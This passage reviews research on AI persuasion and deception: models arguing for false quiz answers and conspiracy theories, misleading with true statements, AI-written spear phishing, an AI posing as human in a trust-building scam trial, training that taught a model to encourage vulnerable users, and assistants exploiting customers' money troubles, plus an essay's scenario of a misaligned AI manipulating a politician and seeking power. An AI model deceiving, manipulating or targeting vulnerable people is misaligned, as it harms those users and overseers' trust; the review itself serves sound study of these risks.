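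Claude's lead over human persuaders in getting people to choose its answer also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points on the first question and falling by about a point with each further question. The decline was detectable only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After people stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer despite Claude's argument, their compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Compliance with human persuaders showed no such drop. Liu and colleagues suspect that Claude's confident style helped it at first and hurt it later, because people who sound certain lose more credibility when they turn out to be wrong. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for humans, and used words such as "absolutely" more often. These analyses were exploratory, though, and Claude was lying about half the time, which gave people much more to notice than if it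 had lied once in a hundred questions.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on beliefs that people might care about more than quiz answers. In total, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and they rated their belief again. A separate fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

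| AI model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | When arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Except for the version told to argue accurately, the models increased belief in false theories about as much as they reduced it. The researchers explicitly allowed the last three to invent evidence. Fact-checking rated 41% of Claude's claims for the theories as false, 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. Claude had the lowest share of false claims and was the most persuasive of the three. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this fits the weak link between accuracy and persuasion in the debating experiments. A fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused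 the task or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points among people assigned to hear its case for the theory.

The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Participants in the last experiment also drafted a social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the proportion likely to share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After hearing the case for it, the proportion rose by less than 9 points with Claude or Grok, which could be chance, and didn't detectably change with Gemini. People may be more careful with claims that could embarrass them in public, but that caution might not protect them from a fraudulent investment, which they would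 accept in private.

### Misleading with true statements

Instructing GPT-4o to argue accurately reduced the share of false claims in its case for the theories from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of those conversations, the AI no longer argued for the theory, and a review of 60 of them found that the AI often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means describing things selectively to mislead. For example, the AI could put two true claims side by side so that they implied a false conclusion.

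Checking each statement separately would miss this, along with most of what the shopping chatbots did. Definitions of deception differ on whether this counts. El-Sayed and colleagues define deception narrowly, as successfully passing off false things as true or true things as false, and describe their definition as a simplification. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a definition from psychology, under which a model deceives if it deliberately conceals or fabricates facts to create or maintain a belief that it considers false. This definition covers concealment, but applying it requires knowing what a model intends and believes.

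*ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, leaves intent out of its definition of deception because a transcript can't establish it. The definition covers any answer whose omissions create a false impression about something that matters, but not fiction, role-play, trivial errors or answers that are merely incomplete. The philosopher Christian Tarsney goes further in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024). He considers a statement deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly, when they have the relevant information and enough time to consider it.

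Under the narrow definition, the gym assistant's silence about the tiresome journey would not count as deception. *ASSERT* and Tarsney would count it as deception if it left the visitor thinking the gym was nearby, because she would change her mind if she saw a map. If a definition leaves out intent, however, an assistant that repeats an outdated timetable in good faith might also count as deceptive. That may be acceptable in an audit, which aims to find misleading answers, but less so when deciding whom to punish.

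### Phishing emails

Phishing is posing as a trustworthy sender to get someone to open a link or give away information. Spear phishing tailors the message to the recipient. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), the latest human study, used GPT-4o to write emails for 180 American workers from details they had supplied. Some emails mentioned only the workplace. Others added the person's name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a coworker and a shared project.

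When the emails used only a person's workplace, people said they would open the link 31.9% of the time. When the emails used every detail, this rose to 43.0%. These percentages are a poor guide to behaviour at work, because participants were stating their intentions and knew that every email was simulated phishing. The comparison between versions is more useful. Among people who wouldn't click, the share who would report the email fell from 37% to 28%, so an employer might also take longer to discover a well-informed lie.

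A mistake in the profile hurts a deceiver more than an honest broker, because a false detail can reveal the whole scheme. One participant had no lesson plans, so he rejected an email that told him to get them. A third of the comments about personal details were negative, usually because the details were wrong or vague. Other participants doubted an email because a genuine request would have come by phone or through the company's chat system, and GPT-4o had no way to get that information.

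*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), a small rating study, tested AI-written phishing emails based on people's public social media posts. Participants rated them less suspicious than real phishing emails and, on average, less suspicious than the harmless emails in the same test. They had not been told the study was about AI-written phishing, but they rated the emails rather than deciding how to respond to emails they had received themselves.

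Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, measured actual clicks among about 7,700 recipients. Their system searched the web for each email address and wrote a message from whatever it found. Personalisation multiplied the click rate by 2.4, according to *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute involved. The paper itself gives a factor of 2.74 over traditional methods. A ratio like this could mean a rise from 1% to 2.7% or from 10% to 27%, which would be very different threats. Still, the study is better evidence than a survey would be that tailored lies get more people to act.

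An older trial produced the best-known figures. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports click rates of 12% for arbitrary phishing emails, 54% for both human experts' emails and fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails with human help. It had only 101 participants in four groups, so each rate could be off by up to 20 points if the groups were of similar size. The arbitrary emails also differed from the others in more than their lack of personal details, so the trial doesn't isolate the value of a profile.

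People who click a phishing link may still close the page without losing anything. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) also measured how many people entered their login details, which about 10% of roughly 9,000 university employees did. Even a stolen password doesn't always lead to a theft. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), the published version of the trial with 101 participants, estimates that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. That figure is calculated rather than measured from actual thefts. Since the AI's emails got no more clicks than the experts' did, most of the extra profit presumably comes from lower costs. The AI's profiles of the targets were accurate in 88% of cases, so it could also replace much of the human research.

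### Scams that begin with friendship

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could build trust gradually. For seven days, 22 people exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human. One was an AI instructed to deny being an AI. On the last day, each partner tried to get the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants and the human with 18%.

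That is about 10 people compared with 4, so chance could explain much of the gap. The apps also differed, as the human partners recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity tool. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, not experienced scammers. Participants did trust the AI more and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Several described it as a good listener. One suspected that it was an AI because its answers were so kind, but believed its denial.

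Nobody lost money in this trial, and installing a free app is a much smaller request than handing over savings. The insiders said that in real scams, workers who have gained a target's trust pass the target to senior staff, who handle the investments. These early-stage workers and their supervisors made up 87% of the staff in a compound the researchers mapped. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages, but none described an AI running a whole scam. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, but it isn't known how much AI has added to these losses.

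Most messages in such a scam are harmless by themselves. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial content filters on 250 simulated scam conversations that stopped before any request for money. The filters flagged some, but every flag was a mistake, such as treating a friendly joke as harassment. Scammers also let victims withdraw small profits at first, so victims have real early evidence that the scammers can be trusted.

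### The adviser who rarely lies

A powerful AI might not need a false identity if most of its advice were good. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical AI trying to convince a politician that a longtime adviser is undermining her. She has previously ignored correct advice from the AI, a mistake that cost her state $40 million. Her chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences, a think tank has criticised his record, and constituents are writing in to complain. When she asks for the case in his defence, the AI gives her the weakest arguments available. Much of the other evidence also traces back to the AI, so six apparent sources may be no more reliable than one.

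The argument doesn't require an AI that can make people believe any claim at all. The claim about the adviser is surprising but possible, like many true things the AI has told her. She also has good reason to trust the AI, because questioning every recommendation would make her slower than rivals who didn't. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in whichever direction it argued.

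Trusting an AI's recommendations without checking them can be sensible overall and still expose a user to a large loss. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, one of which is a lie that would cost the user $10,000, and checking each one takes $20 worth of her time. Checking them all would cost $20,000, twice what it would save. But if only 50 involve large sums, and the lie is among them, she can check those for $1,000 and avoid the loss. An AI that wanted to deceive her would then have to find a lie that didn't look important, or control the sources she used to check it.

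### Exposure, rivals and checking

A deceiver who is caught can lose repeat customers. The quiz takers who realized Claude was deceiving them followed its advice less often afterwards, even though about half of it was correct. However, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* suggests that people might dismiss a lie they discover as an ordinary AI mistake.

Corrections can work well when people get them. In the first conspiracy experiment, after the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and its false claims were rebutted in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. However, the false belief was minutes old, and nobody had acted on it. A politician who dismissed her adviser months ago would have reasons to keep believing she was right. Rebutting false claims would also help less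 if the AI had misled her with true ones.

A rival AI could correct the lie if it was able to see it and wanted to expose it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* doubts that either condition will usually hold, because AIs might cooperate with each other and an assistant that filters someone's information could leave out a rival's warning. Even if she hears both sides, she may not know which to believe. The essay recommends placing AIs with conflicting goals where they can catch one another's lies. It also recommends against giving every copy of a government's AI a shared memory, because that would let the copies coordinate. Outside researchers could also test models for honesty and publish the results.

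### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some forms of deception by AI. It covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the system also leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again if it distorts behaviour and significant harm is likely. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines leave lawful persuasion outside these bans.

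Because the Act refers to effects as well as aims, regulators don't always have to prove that anyone intended to distort people's behaviour. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the law was final, proposed defining deception more narrowly, as an intentional act by an AI that creates a false impression about its own goals, capabilities, operations or effects. That definition might not have covered a chatbot that lied about a gym's refund, since the lie is about the offer and not the chatbot.

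The requirement of significant harm still excludes many small deceptions. Persuading someone to hand over her savings would probably meet it. The invented refund probably wouldn't, because it costs the gym visitor only $10, but ordinary consumer law also prohibits misleading sales practices.

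## Whether a strategy works beyond a narrow group

A lie about a health insurance refund can only work on people who have health insurance. Every strategy has some limit, which raises three questions: whether one strategy works on most people, whether several strategies together reach most people if no single one does, and whether the results carry over to other countries, other subjects, or decisions with more at stake. The answers can differ. For example, flattery might win over only a tenth of the gym's visitors, but the pool pass might win over a different tenth, and another approach a further tenth.

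### How many people one strategy wins over

Few of the strategies in these experiments got most people to do something they wouldn't have done anyway. In the petition experiments, the AI raised the signing rate by about 13 percentage points in one and 20 in the other. If it put nobody off signing, it persuaded between an eighth and a fifth of the people it talked to. The persuasive shopping chatbots redirected about a third of their users, but those users were choosing between free books.

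An average doesn't show who was persuaded. A rise of 13 points could mean that 13% of people were easy to persuade and the rest could not be persuaded, or that everyone had a 13% chance of giving in that day. Researchers can't observe the same person with and without the conversation, so they usually compare groups, such as men and women or Democrats and Republicans.

Different groups of people mostly respond alike to the same message. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) analysed 27 survey experiments and a replication of each, with 101,745 responses in all, and found that, with some exceptions, the treatments had similar effects across subgroups. In tests on 34,000 people, 49 ads from the 2016 US presidential campaign changed vote choice by an average of 0.7 percentage points, with similar effects across states and parties. Newspaper opinion pieces moved Democrats, Republicans and independents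 about equally, and persuaded elites almost as well as the general public. The AI's lead over human experts in the debating experiments also held in 45 of 49 subgroups.

A good message is therefore unlikely to work only on the young or only on Republicans, so a persuader has little to gain from writing a separate message for each group. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) cites evidence that microtargeted messages rarely do better than the single most persuasive message.

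However, people within a group can still differ widely. If flattery works on a fifth of women and a fifth of men, comparing women with men will show no difference, even though flattery fails on four-fifths of people. The susceptible fifth might differ from the rest in some way nobody measured, such as how their day had gone.

### A persuader for everyone

Some salespeople, politicians and cult leaders can talk people into astonishing things. None of them can persuade everybody, but perhaps nearly everybody is susceptible to at least one of them. If so, an AI that had learned all their methods could persuade most people by using the right one on each, without inventing new ones, even if each method worked only on a narrow group.

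Suppose an AI has n strategies, each of which works on a share p of people. If they are independent, so that someone's resistance to one strategy says nothing about their resistance to the others, the share they reach between them is

reach = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 20 strategies each work on 10% of people, independently of one another, at least one will work on 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, of people. This result depends heavily on independence, and people who see through flattery may well see through false urgency too. If 40% of people resist every strategy, but each strategy still works on 10% of people overall, then each must work on a sixth of the remaining 60%. Together the 20 strategies then reach 0.6 × (1 − (5/6)²⁰), or 58%, of people. If all 20 work on the same people, they reach only 10%.

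Failed attempts may also make people suspicious. In the quiz experiment, people who had recognized that one of Claude's arguments was wrong became about a sixth less likely to follow its later advice. If each failure lowered the AI's later chances of success by a sixth, its second strategy would work 8.3% of the time, its third 6.9%, and so on.

| Assumption about the 20 strategies | Share of people reached |
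|---|---|
| Independent | 88% |
| 40% of people resist all of them | 58% |
| Each failure cuts later chances by a sixth | 45% |
| All work on the same people | 10% |

In the third case, adding strategies would barely help, because nearly all the successes come early. Even an unlimited number would reach only about 46% of people. The figure of a sixth comes from people who had caught an AI arguing for something false, so it may be too high for honest offers. For example, a gym visitor can turn down a pool pass without thinking worse of the assistant that offered it.

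If failures have serious consequences, it matters a lot which strategy the AI tries first. With a single attempt and no profile, it would persuade 10% of people. With a perfect profile, and strategies that work independently of one another, it would persuade 88%. Tailoring would then add 78 percentage points, far more than experiments on tailored wording have found. The AIs in those experiments may have been unable to tell which approach suited whom, or the approaches may have mostly worked on the same people.

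The petition experiments provide another hint. An AI that could choose freely among all the strategies raised the signing rate by only 2.5 percentage points more than the best single strategy. Four independent strategies that each persuaded 16% of people could together have persuaded about half. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because a seven-minute conversation leaves hardly any time to try several strategies.

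An AI might also present itself as someone of the same age or background as the person it is trying to persuade. *Shared demographic characteristics do not reliably facilitate persuasion in interpersonal conversations* found, across eight experiments with 6,139 people, that sharing an age, gender or race with the persuader made no meaningful difference, although many of the practitioners and scholars it surveyed expected such similarity to help. In campaign advertising, Hewitt et al. (2024) found no consistent advantage from using a politician as the messenger, appealing to anger, mentioning a new fact or asking directly for a vote. This doesn't refute the argument, because an ad that uses anger could still persuade different people from one that doesn't, even if both persuade equally many. But it does mean that a persuader can't simply look up which technique to add.

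Famous persuaders are also weaker evidence than they seem, because people who join a cult are often looking for something like it. Nobody knows how its leader would have done with a random sample of the public. *slightly super persuasion will do* argues that AI could be very persuasive but concedes that religions struggle to convert adults and have grown mostly through high birth rates, conquest and adoption by rulers. One of its readers points out that the same words work differently coming from a large, frightening man, a small child or an AI. Another replies that an AI can also produce images, video and sound, or persuade a charismatic person to speak for it.

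The argument is more convincing when the AI can change its offers as well as its words. Voters may respond alike to the same ad, but people want different things. On Manifold, cat pictures and play money didn't persuade the host, but donations to causes he cared about did. Someone unpersuaded by 20 arguments for a gym plan might want a pool pass, a lift home or help with a tax return. Experiments that hold the offer fixed can't measure how many people would accept something from a good range of offers.

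### Finance, health and policy in three countries

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues, which compared an AI against one-sided information cards, is the broadest check on whether one AI's results carry over between topics and countries. It tested a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, in nine experiments covering three topics in each of the US, the UK and India. One version of the AI had a hidden goal, such as promoting a risky fund, and was told not to invent misinformation or deceive. Another version had the same sort of goal but was explicitly told to use manipulative tactics.

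The raw counts show how much the subject mattered. "Changed sides" covers only people who had started out on the opposite side from the AI or the cards:

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides on public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides on health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
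| Invested bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Donated bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Spent bonus money on a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

This model would have seemed far more persuasive if tested only on investments than if tested only on supplements. That doesn't necessarily mean people are harder to persuade about their health, because the health cards, which posed as reviews from a focus group, were unusually convincing and left the AI less room to do better. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less helpful on health. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

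The financial request was also attractive. People in Britain and America could invest their extra £1 or $1, which would then double, stay the same or fall by half, while a donation only cost them money. Just over half of the people who read the cards chose to invest.

Manipulating more often did not reliably make the AI more successful. The researchers counted manipulative tactics only for public policy, where 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate contained at least one, compared with 8.8% from the other version. The two versions still did about equally well on all four policy outcomes. Across all three subjects, the version told to manipulate did detectably better on three of the 12 outcomes, all of them changes in belief and two of them about supplements. The researchers detected no difference on the six measures of what people did or agreed to do.

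Some tactics may work better than others. Conversations in which the AI appealed to fear or guilt tended to change fewer minds, while those in which it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information tended to change more. But the AI wasn't assigned these tactics at random. It might have used guilt mainly when people were already resisting, which would make guilt look useless even if it helped. The counts of each tactic also came from an AI judge, which agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult examples.

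Participants in India differed detectably from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, whereas UK and US participants differed from each other in only five of 12. Indian participants were more likely to act or agree to act on health and public policy, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often.

These comparisons pooled people who had talked to the AI with people who had read the cards, so they show that Indian participants were more willing to act, but not whether the AI had a larger effect on them. Testing that effect would require comparing the difference in effect between the AI and the cards in each country. The policies and some of the funds also differed between countries, so nationality isn't the only possible explanation.

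### Genetically modified food in China

*Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a different model, language and subject. In the study, 813 people in China discussed their worries about genetically modified food with a chatbot based on DeepSeek-V3. Many people there distrust such food, partly because of past food scandals and a belief that it serves American interests. The chatbot received each person's demographic details, their views on the food's risks, both, or neither.

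Average attitudes towards the food rose from 3.77 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale, and willingness to buy, eat or share it rose from 3.59 to 4.61. These are large changes for a short chat, but every participant talked to the AI. Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the rise came from the AI's arguments and how much from people guessing what the researchers hoped to find. Participants also reported their willingness without having to eat anything.

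The comparison between the four versions was randomised, so it is better evidence. Knowing a person's demographic details added 0.06 points to the change in attitude and knowing their views on risk added 0.11, but neither effect is distinguishable from zero. Knowing both added 0.19 points. If there were no real effect, a gap that size would arise by chance about 3% of the time, which is fairly weak evidence given that there were three comparisons.

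Xi and colleagues report that the full profile helped mainly people who already saw fewer risks. It added 0.26 points for them, a detectable effect, and 0.16 points for more worried people, which was not detectable. But the two figures are too close to distinguish in this experiment, so the full profile may have worked equally well on both groups. If the difference is real, tailoring would be most useful on people who needed the least persuading.

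The results are similar to those from Britain and America. Conversation with an AI appears to change opinions, and tailoring it to a person's profile adds little. This gives some support for generalising from Western studies, though 94% of the sample had some college education and 87% lived in cities.

### Strategies that need only a few people

A persuader can succeed without reaching most people if it can find the ones who will say yes. *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025) describes how a broadcast ad is wasted on people who don't care about politics and on others who would respond only to a different message. Detailed data could help a propagandist choose both whom to target and what to say. Even if a profile doesn't help in choosing between two pitches, it might still predict fairly well who will accept either.

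Scammers save effort by letting the most gullible targets identify themselves. In a 2012 paper, *Why do Nigerian scammers say they are from Nigeria?*, the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that this is why their messages are so implausible. Sending emails costs almost nothing, but corresponding with the people who reply takes work, and most of them will eventually become suspicious and drop out. An absurd story puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer spends less time on people who will never pay.

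Suppose a scammer sends a million emails, and each victim loses $2,000. Following up a reply costs $20 of a worker's time, or 10 cents with an AI:

| | Plausible story | Absurd story |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from people who will pay | 80 | 50 |
| Replies from people who won't | 20,000 | 500 |
| Result with human workers | Loses $241,600 | Makes $89,000 |
| Result with an AI | Makes $157,992 | Makes $99,945 |

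Only the absurd story is profitable when human workers handle the conversations, but the plausible one makes more money when an AI does, because time wasted on doubters then hardly matters. If Herley's explanation is right, cheap conversation should lead scammers to write more believable messages and pursue people they used to ignore. The figures in this example are invented, but real scam compounds have the same cost structure. In the compound that Gressel and colleagues mapped, most workers handled the early stages of conversations, which are the easiest to automate.

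An AI can also learn to pick out susceptible people without anyone intending it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most rated sensible advice highly, but 2% rated encouragement highly. The model learned to encourage that 2% and to give everyone else sensible advice.

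The model learned to encourage 2% of users and give the rest sensible advice because no other behaviour earns as many good ratings. Encouragement would annoy the other 98%, but the model would lose the 2% if it gave everyone sensible advice. It told users apart by clues in their background notes, such as hints that someone was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, though the effect persisted when the notes didn't mention gullibility. The trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, presumably because the test questions contained few such clues.

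All of these users were simulated, and the model is now very old. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds similar targeting in current models without any special training. The researchers gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant in 540 everyday situations. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended, then told it to promote the other. In one example, an airline passenger who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. When not told to promote either option, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When told to promote the voucher, it cited her lack of money as a reason to take it.

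Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's option, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to promote it. To separate targeting from ordinary salesmanship, Jiang and colleagues compared each troubled customer with one who said the opposite, such as that money was no issue. Among the nine open models, a plainly stated goal raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for their counterparts, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers. Having nobody to talk to made no detectable difference. The models exploited customers who claimed to be knowledgeable slightly more than those who admitted knowing little, perhaps because claimed expertise is easy to flatter.

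The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, which pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of its replies, whatever its instructions. So developers can apparently prevent most of this behaviour, at least in situations this simple.

The customers were scripted, so the study can't show that mentioning someone's money troubles makes them more likely to accept. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective talked to real people. The participants' odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful.

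A strategy that works on only a few people is also easy to miss. If it works every time on 2% of people and never on the rest, its average effect is two percentage points, which most of the experiments described so far were too small to detect. An average effect close to zero can therefore be reassuring about the typical person, but it is almost no evidence about the most vulnerable people.

### When a small advantage is enough

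According to *slightly super persuasion will do*, an AI seeking power wouldn't need to persuade everybody. It could back several ambitious people at once, help each gain influence, and put more effort into whoever was succeeding. History's dictators needed luck as well as skill, but the essay argues that someone who can keep trying needs less luck. The essay also predicts that the heads of AI companies will be easier to win over than most people, because they already believe AI will turn out well and are fond of what they have built.

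How persuasive the AI would have to be depends on whom it needs to persuade. If any one of 200 people could grant its request, and each has a 1% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. If only five people could grant it, the chance is about 5%. To win a vote, the AI would need a majority, but a side that is already close to one has to change only a few minds. Hewitt et al. (2024) cite research finding that the small effects of television advertising on each person can add up to meaningful ones in competitive elections.

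Approaching more people also raises the risk of exposure. If each of the 200 has a 2% chance of reporting the attempt, the chance that at least one does is over 98%. The strategy is therefore much better suited to requests that look innocent, such as for a donation or a vote, than to requests for a password. An AI with good profiles could approach fewer people, but it would then need to know who was likely to report the attempt as well as who was likely to agree.

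The people most attached to an AI may not be the ones it needs. One of the essay's readers observes that most of the people they have seen fall in love with chatbots are older, and about four-fifths are women. The reader adds that engineers and security experts would be more useful to an AI but seem more resistant. This is one person's impression of people online, but a 1% success rate would still be of little use if nobody in that 1% had the authority to do what the strategy requires.

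Other readers doubt that a small advantage would last. People have competed to influence one another throughout their evolution, so human persuasion may be harder to improve on than human mathematics. If AI makes everyone more persuasive, power could also become more evenly spread. None of these experiments tested the essay's assumption that a slightly better persuader can keep its lead while everyone else adapts.

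### People who never start the conversation

Most participants in persuasion experiments are volunteers who do online studies for pay. Their ages and politics probably don't distort the results much. Coppock and colleagues were partly trying to explain why experiments on such volunteers usually give results similar to those from nationally representative samples. If most groups respond alike, having too many people from one group and too few from another makes little difference to the results.

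Even a representative survey includes only people who agreed to take part, so it doesn't measure how many people would be willing to listen to an AI. If an AI persuades 20% of the people who talk to it, but only one in ten of those it approaches will talk, it persuades 2% of the people it approaches. The other nine in ten might be just as persuadable but busy, or they might ignore the AI because they distrust it, in which case it would persuade fewer than 20% of them even if they did talk to it.

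Distrust of a particular AI does seem to make it less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested how well an AI could talk people out of economic misconceptions, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The AI was less persuasive when people had reason to think it was biased against their party. The study didn't detect a difference in this effect between Democrats and Republicans, or between people with more and less trust in AI as a source of reliable information. A rival who wanted to weaken an AI's influence might therefore do better to call it partisan than to argue with each of its claims.

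Experience with AI might also make people harder to persuade. In the Chinese experiment, attitudes changed less among those who had used AI more. Xi and colleagues suggest that frequent users have seen more of its mistakes. However, these users already had more favourable views of the food, so their views may have had less room to improve. If the researchers' explanation is correct, results from people who are new to chatbots will overstate how persuasive chatbots will be in a few years, unless chatbots improve faster than their users learn.

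The phishing trial on university employees avoided the problem of volunteers because nobody agreed in advance to receive the emails, and the trial counted everyone who ignored or deleted one as a failure. Few studies of persuasive conversation do this, but a charity could quite easily run one that does. It would message a random half of its mailing list with an offer to chat, then compare donations from everyone in that half, including those who never replied, with donations from the other half.
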